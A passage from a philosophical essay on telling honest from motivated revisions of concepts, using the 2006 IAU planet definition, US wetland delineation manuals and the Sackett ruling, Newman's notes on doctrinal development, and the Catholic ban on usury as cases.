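- has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and
- has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto and Eris fail the third condition. Members had to be in the room to vote, and only about 400 of some 9,000 took part. Nobody counted the votes for and against. Ekers recalls that the resolution passed comfortably, while the historian Owen Gingerich, who watched by video link, thought the margin was within about six votes.

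### Three measures of orbital dominance

The third condition is badly worded, because no planet clears its orbit completely. Asteroids and comets keep entering it. The defensible idea behind the condition is that some bodies dominate their orbital region, while others share it with many comparable bodies. Astronomers have measured this dominance in at least three ways.

Alan Stern and Harold Levison published the earliest measure in 2002. Their Λ is proportional to the square of a body's mass and inversely proportional to its orbital period, and it indicates how thoroughly the body could scatter smaller objects over the age of the universe. Soter preferred an observable quantity, μ, the body's mass divided by the total mass of everything else sharing its orbital zone, and suggested 100 as the boundary for planets. Margot (2015), in *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets*, calculated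 the mass a body would need to clear its zone within the lifetime of its star. His Π is the body's actual mass divided by that mass, and a body is a planet if its Π is above 1.

| Body | Λ (with Pluto set at 1) | μ | Π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | about 90 million | about 24,000 | 300 |
| Mars | about 300,000 | 5,100 | 54 |
| Ceres | about 0.3 | about 0.33 | 0.040 |
| Pluto | 1 | about 0.08 | 0.028 |

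(The values of Λ, and of μ for Neptune and Pluto, follow from the published formulas and masses.)

On every measure of orbital clearing, a gap of at least three orders of magnitude separates the eight planets from everything else known to orbit the Sun. Roundness shows no such gap, because bodies deviate from it to every degree. The asteroid Vesta is 538 kilometres across and clearly not a sphere, while Saturn's icy moon Mimas looks round at 395 kilometres.

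Stern and Levison introduced Λ before Eris was discovered, and they did not use it to exclude anything. They counted bodies on both sides of the gap as planets of different kinds, and Stern is now one of Metzger's co-authors. Whatever the motives in Prague, nobody constructed the gap to get rid of Pluto, and that matters for the honesty of the revision.

Soter attributes the gap to how the bodies formed. Those above it swept up or scattered most of the material in their zone, and those below it stopped growing early. Mercury has only 25 times the mass of Pluto, but its μ is about a million times greater. So if we learn that a body is a planet in this sense, we also learn something about its history and surroundings.

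We learn less about the body itself. For our solar system, Π is 807 times a body's mass divided by its distance from the Sun raised to the power 9/8, with mass and distance measured in multiples of Earth's. With no other change to either body, Pluto would count as a planet at Earth's distance, with a Π of about 1.8, and Mercury would not count as one at Pluto's distance, with a Π of about 0.7.

### The case for a geophysical concept

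Metzger and colleagues would define a planet as any body massive enough for gravity to make it round but not massive enough for nuclear fusion, whatever it orbits. Pluto, Eris and Ceres would be planets, and so would our Moon, Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Titan. The main argument for this definition is that complicated things happen in this size range. Dust grains and most asteroids are too small to separate into core and crust, and stars are so hot that much of their structure evens out. Mountains, volcanoes, oceans, weather and life all need something in between. So if a body is in this range, it may have a layered interior and a geological history. When the New Horizons spacecraft flew past Pluto in 2015, it photographed mountains of ice and flowing glaciers of nitrogen, which nobody could have inferred from Pluto's failure to clear its orbit.

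They also appeal to the way planetary scientists work. In a limited search, they found 149 cases since the 1960s in which researchers called a moon a planet, usually when discussing its atmosphere, interior or surface. Scientists discussing "Earth as a planet" bring up topics such as plate tectonics, magnetism and the origin of life, but never the clearing of its orbit. They also found no papers that used orbital dominance to form further hypotheses about a body. If that is right, the IAU's concept does badly by Lakatos's standard, since it organises what astronomers already knew and suggests little that is new.

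The rest of their case is historical. Galileo saw mountains on the Moon, which everyone already called a planet, and argued from its likeness to Earth that Earth could be a planet too. He also called Jupiter's moons planets, and astronomers went on classing moons as "secondary planets" into the 1920s. On this account, the idea that planets are few and orderly came from popular almanacs and sermons. Astrologers needed a short list and preachers wanted the heavens to display a tidy design, but by 1860 astronomers were counting 62 asteroids as planets, as well as the moons. Astronomers lost interest in the solar system between about 1910 and 1955, and with nobody working on the question, they absorbed the popular concept they had grown up with.

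Metzger and colleagues found no published scientific argument from that period for excluding moons. The status of asteroids, by contrast, changed within about ten years of papers in the early 1950s that gave reasons for changing it. Metzger and colleagues also report that some astronomers in Prague argued that the public would not accept a large number of planets, and they found no record of anyone asking why the public expected a small number.

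The history is valuable, and if it is correct, the exclusion of moons is a good example of a concept drifting without a rationale and without anyone gaining much by it. But the history can't show that the IAU's concept is a poor one, just as Kekulé's dream can't discredit the structure he proposed for benzene. The gap in orbital dominance exists regardless of what almanac-makers would have preferred. The 149 cases are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same researchers write "moon" or "satellite". And the geophysical category is very broad. Metzger and colleagues concede that Mercury and Jupiter have few geological features in common, but answer that overlaps with other planets link the two indirectly. Someone told only that a body is a planet can't predict much from an indirect link. The IAU's category also includes both Mercury and Jupiter, so this objection doesn't much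 help either side.

### The quantitative definition of 2024

*Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets* (Margot, Gladman and Yang, 2024) proposes a replacement for the IAU's definition, which is vague and excludes planets of other stars. Under the proposal, a planet orbits one or more stars, brown dwarfs (bodies too small to burn hydrogen as stars do) or stellar remnants, and is massive enough to dominate its orbit by the Π criterion. Its mass must be at least 10²¹ kilograms, which makes a nearly round shape likely, but less than 13 times Jupiter's and less than about a twenty-fifth of the mass of the object it orbits. The paper also offers a simpler version with only two mass limits, 10²³ kilograms and 13 Jupiter masses. Ganymede and Titan are above that lower limit and are excluded only because they orbit planets.

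To group the solar system's bodies impartially, they used clustering algorithms, which sort data without being given the groups in advance. The algorithms separated the 35 most massive bodies into those that orbit the Sun and those that orbit planets, and then, using Π, separated the eight planets from the ten largest other bodies orbiting the Sun. They maintain that the method leaves no room for bias, which is true of the sorting but not of their choice of data. The first result came from the size of each body's orbit, and because moons orbit close to their planets while planets orbit far from the Sun, the moons were likely to be grouped together. Data on surfaces and interiors might well have grouped Europa with Mars.

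Their direct reply to Metzger is better. Io's volcanoes and the curved cracks in Europa's ice exist because those moons orbit Jupiter, so a concept that ignores what a body orbits obscures part of its geology. They add that Earth could keep an atmosphere and oceans because it dominated its orbital zone and gathered enough material. Both arguments explain known facts rather than predict new ones, but they show that orbits matter to geologists.

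The proposal also covers other planetary systems, where orbits and masses can usually be measured but shapes can't. Margot and colleagues calculated Π for 5,443 known planets of other stars, and all of them passed, the lowest with a value of about 85. This is reassuring for the definition, but a category that includes every known case can't distinguish between them. In the 2015 paper, Margot acknowledged that small bodies might be missing only because current instruments can't detect them. He added that if better instruments still found none, astronomers would need to explain why. That would be the kind of predictive gain Lakatos wanted.

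Margot and Gladman submitted the longer version to the IAU as a draft resolution, but by March 2024 the union appeared to have decided against voting on it that year. UCLA's *Scientific definition of a planet says it must orbit our sun* (2024) announced that Margot would still present the proposal at the General Assembly in August 2024. Margot and Gladman expected no meaningful action before the next assembly, in 2027.

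### Different concepts predict different things

Suppose astronomers find a new body and tell us only that it is a planet. If they mean it in the IAU's sense, we can expect it to have its orbit more or less to itself. If they mean it in the geophysical sense, we can expect a round body, probably with a layered interior, but we learn nothing about its neighbours. Each concept reduces error about some facts and not about others. We can't compare the total reduction from each without first deciding how much each kind of fact counts, and we can't derive that from the mathematics. Davis accepts this limit, writing that if people disagree about whether taste or texture matters more in deciding whether a substitute is really meat, the calculation favours neither side.

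Brigandt (2006) argues in *Scientific Practice, Conceptual Change, and the Nature of Concepts* that a scientific concept includes what it refers to, the inferences it supports, and an epistemic goal, meaning what a scientific community is trying to find out or explain by using it. On his account, scientists revise a concept rationally if the new version achieves that goal better than the old one did.

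Brigandt's example is homology. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper are homologous, which means they are the same structure in different species. Biologists before Darwin recognised such structures by their position in the body and development in the embryo, and explained them by laws of growth or an ideal body plan. After Darwin, they redefined homologous structures as those inherited from a common ancestor. They could have accepted evolution and kept the old definition, so the new facts did not force the change. Brigandt thinks the change was rational because biologists still had the same purposes for the concept, comparing the anatomy of species and classifying them, and the new definition helped them do both.

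The goals diverged in the twentieth century. Biologists who reconstruct family trees now use one concept of homology, those who study how bodies develop use another, and most molecular biologists use a third, which depends on similar sequences in genes and proteins. Developmental biologists count the vertebrae in one animal's spine as homologous to each other, but biologists who reconstruct family trees do not.

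"Planet" seems to have reached the same stage. People who study how planetary systems form and stay stable have good reason to use a concept that depends on orbits, while people who study surfaces and interiors have good reason not to. On Brigandt's account, both concepts can be rational, and the mistake in Prague was to make one of them official for everybody.

### Choosing the goal to suit

If the goal sets the standard, a motivated reviser might choose a goal that makes the desired revision look good. Davis's engineer does this crudely by adding the supplier's revenue to the score. The house seller could more subtly say that "safe" was always meant to be about burglary. Houses on the plain may really have fewer break-ins, so the new category might support true predictions, but not the ones the buyers were relying on.

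Brigandt's account partly protects against this. The goal comes from a community's continued use of a term, so no single person can assign it. A community may change its goals rationally, for instance by dropping a question that scientists have answered or adding one on which evidence suggests they can make progress. But Brigandt expects such changes to be gradual. A goal that first appears alongside the revision it justifies deserves suspicion. The seller would have to show that buyers were using "safe" to avoid burglars before the 20 houses came up for sale.

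This protection is weaker when the whole community shares the payoff. If every house in town were on the plain, the residents might all come to agree that "safe" was about burglary, and only outsiders would object. The test then has to use the predictions that outsiders need.

Dynamicists and geologists had both been pursuing their goals for decades before Eris was discovered, so neither side invented its goal for the planet dispute. But both had something to gain from how the word was defined. Ekers recalls dynamicists saying that a definition without orbit-clearing would insult half the planetary scientists, and Stern led the New Horizons mission, which had launched seven months before the vote toward Pluto, then the ninth planet. Such an interest can influence which goal people think should govern the word schoolchildren learn, even if it doesn't affect their predictions. Predictive gain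 can show that a concept serves its goal well, but it can't settle which of two honest goals the word should serve.

### Concepts that serve coordination

Some readers of Davis's posts objected that prediction is not the only purpose of a concept. One critic observed that people can make predictions about money, but that this is not mainly what money is for. A national border is another example, since people's acceptance of it settles whose police may act where. Davis had dismissed the comparison between categories and borders, arguing that nobody uses a country to infer longitude from latitude. At least one reader thought this avoided the interesting question.

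Davis challenged the critic to name a use of concepts other than prediction, coordination, deception or self-fulfilling prophecy. The critic asked why coordination was not already an exception to the thesis that prediction is the standard for judging concepts. Davis had acknowledged that people with shared aims may need to settle on a category simply so that they all use the same one, but his defence of the thesis did not really answer the question.

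The critics seem to be right that coordination is a separate and legitimate purpose. But it is a weaker excuse for motivated revision than it may appear, because there are usually several boundaries that everyone could find and would accept. If the town needs a line for flood insurance, the edge of the hill works at least as well as the seller's line and predicts floods better. Someone who defends a revision as a useful convention should therefore be able to explain why a more informative boundary would not also have worked as a convention.

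The IAU had a real coordination problem in 2006, because astronomers needed an agreed name for Eris and the IAU's rules did not provide one. Metzger and colleagues reply that it should have changed the rules. Zoologists' code for naming animals deliberately leaves each zoologist free to classify them differently, and a similar code would have let the IAU name Eris without voting on what a planet is.

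## Agreement among disinterested judges, and the definition of a wetland

Another way to judge a revision is to see whether people who know the subject but gain nothing from the answer agree about it. This test doesn't rely on predictive gain, which could not settle whether "planet" should be defined for people who study orbits or people who study surfaces.

The idea is old. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith advised people to look at their own conduct as an impartial spectator would, someone who understands the situation but has no stake in the outcome. The American philosopher Roderick Firth argued in 1952 that to call an act right is to say how an ideal observer would react to it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent.

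Smith and Firth need only one judge because they imagine one without the relevant faults. Real judges have faults, so we need several judges. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1878 that the truth is the opinion on which all who investigate are fated to agree in the end. His example was scientists measuring the speed of light by different methods, some by observing the moons of Jupiter and others with apparatus on Earth. Their results may differ at first but converge as the methods improve. This agreement is impressive because we have no reason to expect a fault in one method to appear in the others.

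### Why the judges' errors must be independent

Using the invented figures from the payoff calculation, if one disinterested person supports a revision, the probability that it is better rises from 50% to 80%. If a second person independently reaches the same view, the probability rises to about 94%. If the second person only relied on the first person's judgment, it stays at 80%.

Most real judges fall somewhere in between. Suppose *n* surveyors each estimate how many acres of a property are wetland, and their errors are of similar size and cancel out in the long run. If the errors are independent, the expected squared error of the surveyors' average is one surveyor's divided by *n*. If each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, it is one surveyor's multiplied by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The group is therefore only as accurate as this number of independent surveyors:

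*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 40 surveyors and a correlation of 0.25, this is 40/10.75, or about 3.7.

| Judges | Effective number if *r* = 0.05 | If *r* = 0.25 | If *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 13.6 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Adding judges soon stops helping, because if the correlation *r* between judges is positive, the effective number of judges can't exceed 1/*r*. The formula is exact only for averages of this kind, but it is also a reason for caution about votes and surveys, including the 2026 survey of experts on defining death.

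Judges with no stake in the outcome can still make correlated errors. They may have had the same teachers, read the same few studies or deferred to the same senior colleague. Agreement among a hundred people who had all watched blue dots become rare would have been poor evidence that the wider concept of blue was better. We also can't find *r* by counting how often judges agree, since they may agree because they are right. We would need cases with known answers, and there are rarely any in a dispute about a definition.

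The correlation can also be negative. If two judges have opposite interests, their errors will tend to cancel, and a pair with a correlation of −0.5 is as accurate as four independent judges. So one can put together a good panel by finding people with no interests, or by choosing people whose interests oppose each other and seeing what they can agree on.

### "No net loss" and the three manuals

In the United States, a landowner who wants to fill a wetland may need a federal permit under the Clean Water Act. The National Research Council's *Wetlands* (1995) estimates that by the mid-1980s, Americans had drained or filled about 117 million acres in the contiguous states, half of the original total, often with the government's encouragement. The word "wetland" is fairly new in common use, and the National Research Council suggests that people adopted it as a euphemism for "swamp".

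The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues the permits, settled on a legal definition in 1977. Roughly, a wetland is land that water floods or saturates often enough, and for long enough, to support mainly plants adapted to saturated soil. An inspector still needs to know how often and how long the land must be wet, and how near the surface the water must be. Manuals specify these thresholds, so they supply the criterion, while the definition can stay as it is.

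George H. W. Bush promised "no net loss" of wetlands in his 1988 presidential campaign, and the blog daveberta.ca quotes him later promising to keep that pledge. According to E&E News' *How George H.W. Bush (eventually) rescued U.S. wetlands*, the policy was vague, and four federal agencies were still using their own manuals to identify wetlands. The agencies published a joint manual in January 1989, and the Bush administration proposed a stricter one in August 1991. The National Research Council compares both with the Army Corps of Engineers' 1987 manual.

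| | 1987 Corps manual | 1989 joint manual | 1991 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the land must be wet in the growing season | Over 12.5% of the season, or 5–12.5% with other evidence | 7 days | 15 days flooded, or 21 days saturated |
| Depth at which saturation counts | Within 30 cm of the surface | Within 15–46 cm, depending on the soil | At the surface |
| Proof of water, soil and plants | Each separately, with some exceptions | Strong evidence of two can establish the third | Each separately, and neither soil nor plants can show the presence of water |

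The 1987 manual and the 1991 proposal differed mainly in the evidence they required, not in the number of days of wetness. In a growing season of 200 days, the manual required more than 25 days, or between 10 and 25 with other evidence, which doesn't look more lenient than the proposal's 21. But the manual let an inspector infer wetness from indirect signs. The proposal required direct evidence of how long the water had stayed, and records of water depth counted only if they covered at least three years of normal rainfall. Under the proposal, an inspector who visited a marsh in a dry August might be certain it was a wetland but unable to prove it.

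### Who wanted the change, and what it would have removed

The Christian Science Monitor's *Wetlands Squishiness* (December 1991) reported that the 1989 manual had angered business and farming groups. Some of the anger came from a mistaken belief that the manual did not exempt farmland. *Protecting Ecologically Valuable Wetlands Without Destroying Property Rights* (Laffer, 1991), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reported that such criticism had led the Council on Competitiveness, a cabinet-level body chaired by Vice President Dan Quayle, to plan revisions. An environmental campaigner told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the effort recalled earlier attempts to define wetlands politically instead of scientifically.

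Landowners and the president both stood to gain considerably from a narrower definition of wetland. Landowners would need fewer permits, and the president could more easily keep a promise about wetlands. The council probably would not have taken up the technical question of soil saturation if nobody had wanted to build on the land.

The National Research Council also collected estimates of what the 1991 proposal would have done. After field tests in the Pacific Northwest, a team from four agencies concluded that it would cut the area counted as wetland by more than half, compared with either earlier manual. Based on field tests in Louisiana, scientists expected 30% of the state's bottomland hardwood wetlands to stop qualifying. Two conservation groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the World Wildlife Fund, estimated that about 50% of the country's remaining wetlands would no longer qualify,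 including 23% of Everglades National Park and 80% of the Great Dismal Swamp.

The conservation groups wanted to defeat the proposal, and a coalition to restore the Louisiana coast had helped with the tests there, so we should be as suspicious of these figures as we would be of a developer's. The agency team is more credible, though its members may have been attached to the manuals they used every day. Still, all the estimates agree in direction, and a definition that excludes most of the Great Dismal Swamp clearly no longer matches what people meant by "wetland".

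### Had the 1989 manual already widened the term?

Defenders of the 1991 proposal had a serious argument that they were only undoing an earlier revision. Reason's *The Swamp Thing* (1991), an article in a libertarian magazine, argued that the 1989 manual had given ambitious regulators an expansive new definition. It noted that the manual's contributors included Bernard Goode, who had run the Corps's permit office from 1981 to 1989. In theory, land had to pass tests of water, soil and vegetation to count as a wetland, but the article described the tests as very elastic and complained that the burden of proof fell on the owner. The White House press secretary, Marlin Fitzwater, made a similar case in the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Offers New Wetlands Policy; Critics Assail It*, saying that not every mud puddle was a wetland and that the president wanted a "common-sense definition".

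Part of this is right. The National Research Council found that the 1989 manual would usually produce the widest boundaries of the three, and that those from the 1987 manual would be somewhat narrower in most cases. Regulators and conservationists also stood to gain from a wider criterion, which gave regulators more authority and conservationists more protected land. If we examine the 1991 proposal for motivated drift, we should examine the 1989 manual for it too.

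But *Reason* also claimed, wrongly, that regulators had previously identified wetlands by the functions the land performed and had only now turned to water, soil and plants. The 1977 definition already referred to all three, and the 1987 manual tested for them. Bush made his pledge in 1988, before the 1989 joint manual existed, so anyone who thought the joint manual had unfairly enlarged the promise could have gone back to the 1987 one. Congress did more or less that in 1992, when it directed the Corps to use the 1987 manual and to let landowners have their land reassessed. The administration's proposal went much further. In the Pacific Northwest, it would have halved even the area that counted as wetland under the 1987 manual. The complaint about the 1989 manual therefore justifies only a small part of the narrowing.

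### The panel of 1995

In 1993, with two manuals discredited, Congress asked for a National Research Council study of how wetlands should be defined. The council, which advises the government on scientific questions, chose seventeen people for their "special competencies and with regard for appropriate balance". Eleven worked at universities, one of them at a law school. The others came from Shell Oil, the World Wildlife Fund, an environmental consultancy, a law firm, the Federal Highway Administration and Alaska's fish and game department. The group visited wetlands in five regions and heard from home builders, farmers and the paper industry.

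The panel concluded that water is what causes a wetland, but that other evidence is often more useful for identifying one. A wetland's characteristic soils and plants can't develop without repeated, lasting saturation. The water table is hard to measure and changes through the year, whereas soil and plants reflect how wet the land has been over a long time. The National Research Council therefore considers it scientifically defensible to infer the water from the soil or the vegetation where nobody has altered the drainage. Where somebody has, inspectors must examine the water directly, because permanently drained land is no longer a wetland, even though its soil and plants may survive for a while.

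This supports the 1989 manual on the point where it differed most from the 1991 proposal. However, the panel suggested a provisional threshold of 14 days in most years, which is twice the 1989 figure and one day short of the 15 days of flooding in the 1991 proposal. Land could meet the panel's threshold without standing water, because saturation anywhere in the top 30 cm of soil counted.

The panel found that the 1991 proposal's documentation requirements were impractical and would have excluded "numerous true wetlands". It recommended a new manual that would borrow from all the existing ones, rather than a return to the 1989 manual. It also judged current practice, which by then meant the 1987 manual, to be sound in most respects.

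The panel was balanced rather than disinterested, which should have made some of its members' errors cancel out. Several of its conclusions were also unwelcome to groups that had a voice on it. Its members included an employee of an oil company, yet its report rejected the narrower criterion. They also included an employee of the World Wildlife Fund, yet the report refused to count riparian zones, the strips of land beside rivers, as wetlands. The panel thought that these strips do much of the same good as wetlands, but that most of them are not wet often enough to qualify. It wrote that if the country wants to protect riparian zones, it should pass a law about them rather than define them as wetlands. A committee that simply wanted more land protected would have had little reason to say this.

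The panel was less independent than its size suggests. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Agriculture paid for a study of their own methods, and agency staff helped to organise the field trips. Writing for the Ecological Society of America in 1992, five ecologists criticised the 1991 proposal. Three of them, Barbara Bedford, Mark Brinson and Joy Zedler, later sat on the panel, so they had already taken a public position on one of the questions. The members also reached their consensus through discussion. If we guess that their errors had a correlation of 0.25, the seventeen members count as 3.4 independent judges. Their consensus is still useful evidence, and it agrees with the agency field tests, but a better study would have sent experts separately to the same sites without telling them who owned the land or which manual their answers would favour.

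### Schiappa on the politics of definition

In his 1996 essay *Toward a Pragmatic Approach to Definition*, the American rhetoric scholar Edward Schiappa used this dispute to argue that we should ask how to use the word "wetland", given what we want it for, rather than what a wetland really is. On his view, every definition serves someone's purposes, including one in a manual written by scientists, so it matters which purposes a definition serves and who has the power to impose it.

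Looking for disinterested judges is still worthwhile despite Schiappa's argument, which may seem to leave them no neutral definition to find. How much land to protect is a question of values, but as with "poison", once people have settled what they want the word "wetland" for, the facts determine what it covers. The 1991 proposal would have counted some land as wetland and excluded other land with the same water, soil and plants, depending on which records happened to exist.

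The panel handled this by separating two kinds of definition. A reference definition describes wetlands without regard to any agency or law, while a regulatory definition may leave some wetlands out for political or administrative reasons. For example, farm legislation excluded much of Alaska's permafrost wetland. The National Research Council accepted that a government may do this but insisted that the land was still wetland.

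### Which wetlands the law protects

The Clean Water Act covers "the waters of the United States", and the later disputes have mostly been about that phrase. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled for an Idaho couple who wanted to build a house near a lake. EPA's *Updated Definition of "Waters of the United States"* (2026) quotes the Court's test, under which the Act covers a wetland only if it has a continuous surface connection to a body of water that is itself covered, so that it is difficult to say where the water ends and the wetland begins. A marsh that fails this test is still a wetland, but it loses federal protection.

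In November 2025 EPA and the Army proposed a rule to apply the decision. A protected wetland would have to touch a covered body of water and have surface water at least during the wet season. In September 2026 they added a stricter option, under which the wetland would need surface water all year in ordinary conditions, apart from one dry period of up to 30 days. That is about 335 days of surface water, compared with the 15 days of flooding that the 1991 proposal would have required. EPA expects that most wetlands now covered because they are adjacent to other waters would lose coverage under this option, since most wetlands do not hold surface water all year.

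The rule was still not final in November 2026, when National Law Review's *New WOTUS Rule* expected it late that year or early in 2027. A permitting law signed on 3 December changes how the government issues and defends wetland permits, but Hunton's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA*, a law firm's summary, lists no change in which wetlands the Act covers. According to Cook's *Texas landowners' plans to build may hinge on federal rules for wetlands*, litigation has left 26 states under an older framework and 24 under an amended rule from 2023. Two identical marshes on either side of a state border may therefore have different legal protection, even though ecologists would classify them the same way.

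### Narrowing the word or narrowing the protection

Suppose a county has 1,000 acres of wetland and has promised no net loss. Its officials adopt a manual that reclassifies 500 of those acres as dry land, and developers then fill 100 of the 500. The official record shows no loss. If the officials had instead withdrawn protection from the same 500 acres but still called them wetlands, the record would show 100 acres lost, and voters could ask what happened to the promise.

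Developers fill the same land in both versions, but open narrowing is more honest because people can still see what is lost and argue about whether the loss is justified. The 2025 announcement was fairly candid in this sense. The Independent's *EPA moves to limit scope of clean water law* reports that the agency said it was redefining the law's scope to limit the wetlands it covers. Officials in 1991 also published their proposal and invited comments, but they presented it as an account of what a wetland is. Someone could avoid the problem by coining a new word for protected land, but the public already sympathizes with protecting "wetlands", which is a reason to want control of that word.

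If the dispute moves from "wetland" to another term, that term can be revised dishonestly too. In *Sackett*, all nine justices agreed that the Act did not cover the couple's land, but four of them, in an opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, objected that the majority had in effect replaced "adjacent" wetlands with "adjoining" ones. Some commenters on the 2025 proposal similarly argued that the agencies had promised to leave the definition of "wetlands" alone, but had then defined "continuous surface connection" so narrowly that the definition of "wetlands" no longer had any effect.

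The agencies justify the stricter option by arguing that *Sackett* is best read as requiring a surface water connection, not merely contact between the wetland and the water beside it. Federal judges are a reasonable group to test this reading on because they usually have no land at stake and decide their cases separately, although they all read the same opinion and often cite each other. So far they have not agreed. Commenters cite courts in Florida and Idaho to support the agencies' reading, but EPA acknowledges that other lower courts have held that *Sackett* does not require a surface water connection. EPA has been open about how much land its option would remove, but it can't yet claim that disinterested judges agree with its reading of *Sackett*.

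## Historical tests, and the Catholic teaching on usury

When independent judges disagree, as the lower courts do about *Sackett*, it may help to look at how people used a term in the past and what happened after they revised it. The best-known historical tests of this kind come from the English theologian John Henry Newman. He wrote about religious doctrines rather than single words, but he too had to tell the development of an idea from its corruption.

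### Newman's seven notes

In 1845 Newman was an Anglican about to become a Roman Catholic. Anglicans commonly objected that Rome had corrupted the faith of the first Christians by adding to it, for instance with prayers to the saints. In *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine*, Newman answered that some additions only bring out what an idea contained from the start, and he listed seven signs of a faithful development. He revised the book in 1878. The examples below are his, from the revised chapter *Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions*, which the website Newman Reader reproduces.

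- Preservation of type: the later form keeps the basic make of the earlier one. A young bird changes a great deal as it grows, but it does not grow into a fish. We call a magistrate corrupt if he decides cases for money, because doing justice is what the office is for.
- Continuity of principles: doctrines may multiply, but the principles behind them stay the same. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, treated early-morning preaching as one of his principles and warned that the Methodists would dwindle if they dropped it.
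- Power of assimilation: a living idea can take in material from outside without breaking up, as a body takes in food. A state might adopt some of Jeremy Bentham's legal reforms and still be in substance the state it was.
- Logical sequence: looking back, one can see that the later teaching follows from the earlier, even if nobody reasoned it out at the time. King Jeroboam feared that subjects who went to worship in Jerusalem would return to its king, so he set up golden calves at home. Idolatry followed from the politics of a breakaway kingdom.
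- Anticipation of the future: hints of the later form appear early. The first monks were better known for manual labour than for study, but Pachomius, who wrote the first monastic rule, required a library in every house. The learned Benedictines of later centuries therefore had a precedent.
- Conservation of the past: the addition supports and clarifies what came before. When England's Long Parliament took over executive power, it seemed to be extending the people's liberties. Newman thought it weakened them, because they depended on keeping the makers of laws apart from those who carried them out.
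- Lasting vigour: corruption soon ends in collapse, while a true development stays active for a long time. Endurance alone is not enough. The official paganism of the ancient world lasted for centuries out of habit and then crumbled at the first breath of persecution.

These are signs of fidelity, not of truth. Newman argued that Lutheran theology had moved in orderly steps from Luther's creed to what he regarded as unbelief, and concluded that this unbelief was a faithful development of Luther's idea. Conversely, a revision that corrects a serious mistake may look like a corruption. Noonan (1993) observes in *Development in Moral Doctrine* that the Catholic Church's present defence of human freedom does not corroborate its earlier acceptance of slavery. The Orthodox theologian David Bentley Hart, quoted in Church Life Journal, complains more generally that Newman looked only towards "the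 receding horizon of the past".

Newman grew more cautious about what the seven signs could show. In 1845 he called them tests. By 1878 he called them notes "of varying cogency", although the word "test" still appears in places. *Development of Doctrine*, by the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, goes further and says that none of them is conclusive. It also says that he wrote the book in six months to clear his way to becoming a Catholic. He joined the Church while the book was still at the printer's, then offered it to the Catholic authorities for revision. They declined, partly because they thought readers would find it more persuasive as he had written it.

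The test of independence from payoff is hard to apply to Newman. His conversion coincided with his leaving Oxford, so in worldly terms he had more to lose than to gain. But he badly wanted to know that he could convert with a clear conscience, and he drew up the notes when he already knew which doctrines would have to pass them, much like a hiring committee that writes its criteria after meeting the candidates.

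### Mozley's objection

J. B. Mozley, an Anglican who later became a professor of divinity at Oxford, replied to Newman in January 1847. In *The Theory of Development*, he accepted that Christianity was bound to develop but argued that Newman had left out the most common way for a good thing to go wrong, which is by excess. Courage can become rashness, and generosity can become extravagance. A rash soldier keeps the type of courage, since he still has the indifference to his own safety that we admire in brave people, but he has too much of it.

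Newman defined corruption as the destruction of an idea's type, so by his definition anything that merely exaggerates the type counts as sound. Mozley compared this to an old joke about a scholar locked in Oxford's Bodleian Library after closing time. The scholar calls from the window to be let out, and the beadle below answers that he can't be inside, because nobody is in the Bodleian after four o'clock.

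Newman had also asked when, in the unbroken history of Catholic teaching, a corruption could have slipped in. Mozley thought this demand unreasonable, because anyone can see that a man's thrift has turned into meanness even if nobody can name the day he went too far. Mozley's main theological example is purgatory. Early Christians prayed for the dead and believed that they were at rest, though many also expected some kind of purification before heaven. The idea of purification gradually grew until people were thought to spend the whole period between death and heaven in a place of fire, and the Church was accepting money to shorten their time there.

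The best reply on Newman's behalf uses his note about conserving the past, which says that a true development "illustrates, not obscures" the body of thought it comes from. If purgatory drove out the older belief that the faithful dead are at rest, as Mozley says it did, then it obscured that belief and fails this test. Newman also reports that Catholics and Protestants who argued about devotion to Mary agreed that a doctrine which damaged what it grew from would be corrupt. Protestants said the devotion drew people's minds away from Christ, while Catholics said it protected the doctrine of Christ's mercy.

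So the notes can catch exaggeration, but only if someone judges from the result whether the new part has crowded out the old. Mozley wanted people to make that judgment. He noticed that Newman mentions excess in discussing this note, and complained that Newman then drops the subject. Witt, an Anglican theologian, still regards Mozley's criticism as decisive. It does seem decisive against the 1845 definition, but less so against the notes if conservation of the past is the most important of them.

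### The ban on usury and its exceptions

Newman and Mozley argued mainly about doctrines such as purgatory, which are hard to check against anything outside theology. Usury is a better test of the notes because it concerns a rule about money, whose effects are visible. Most people now use "usury" to mean charging too much interest. Noonan, who wrote the standard history, shows that from about 1150 to 1550 the Catholic Church used it for any profit on a loan, however small. Even hoping for such a profit was a mortal sin. Popes, bishops and three general councils taught this, and one of the councils declared that anyone who stubbornly denied it should be punished as a heretic.

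The ban allowed a lender to avoid a loss. Burke (2020), in *Usury Redux*, a summary of Noonan's history, explains that a lender could ask for more than the principal if he had a "just title" to it, meaning a reason outside the loan. The two main titles were loss suffered and profit forgone. Suppose a farmer lends a neighbour 100 florins, so he cannot afford to mend his barn, and rain ruins grain worth 6 florins. If he charges 6 florins on top of the principal, he is only as well off as if he had never lent. If he had instead given up a share in a trading voyage that would have earned him 8 florins, he could claim 8 for the forgone profit.

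Profit forgone was at first a narrow exception to the ban on usury. Hansen (2024), in *The Scholastics*, traces it to Cardinal Hostiensis in the thirteenth century, who accepted it only for occasional loans made out of charity, which excluded professional lenders. Later theologians widened it into something like opportunity cost, the value of the best other use for the money. In a town where anyone can buy a share in a business, every lender gives up some other use, so the exception could in principle cover every loan.

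Merchants could also reach the same result without a loan. Decock (2012), in *In Defense of Commercial Capitalism*, describes the "triple contract" as a sophisticated technique for getting round the ban. It combined three agreements, each of which was lawful by itself. With invented figures, it works like this:

1. An investor puts 1,000 florins into a merchant's business for a year. His share of the profit should be about 100 florins, but it might be nothing, and he might lose his capital.
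2. He gives up 30 florins of the expected profit, and in return the merchant insures the 1,000 florins against loss.
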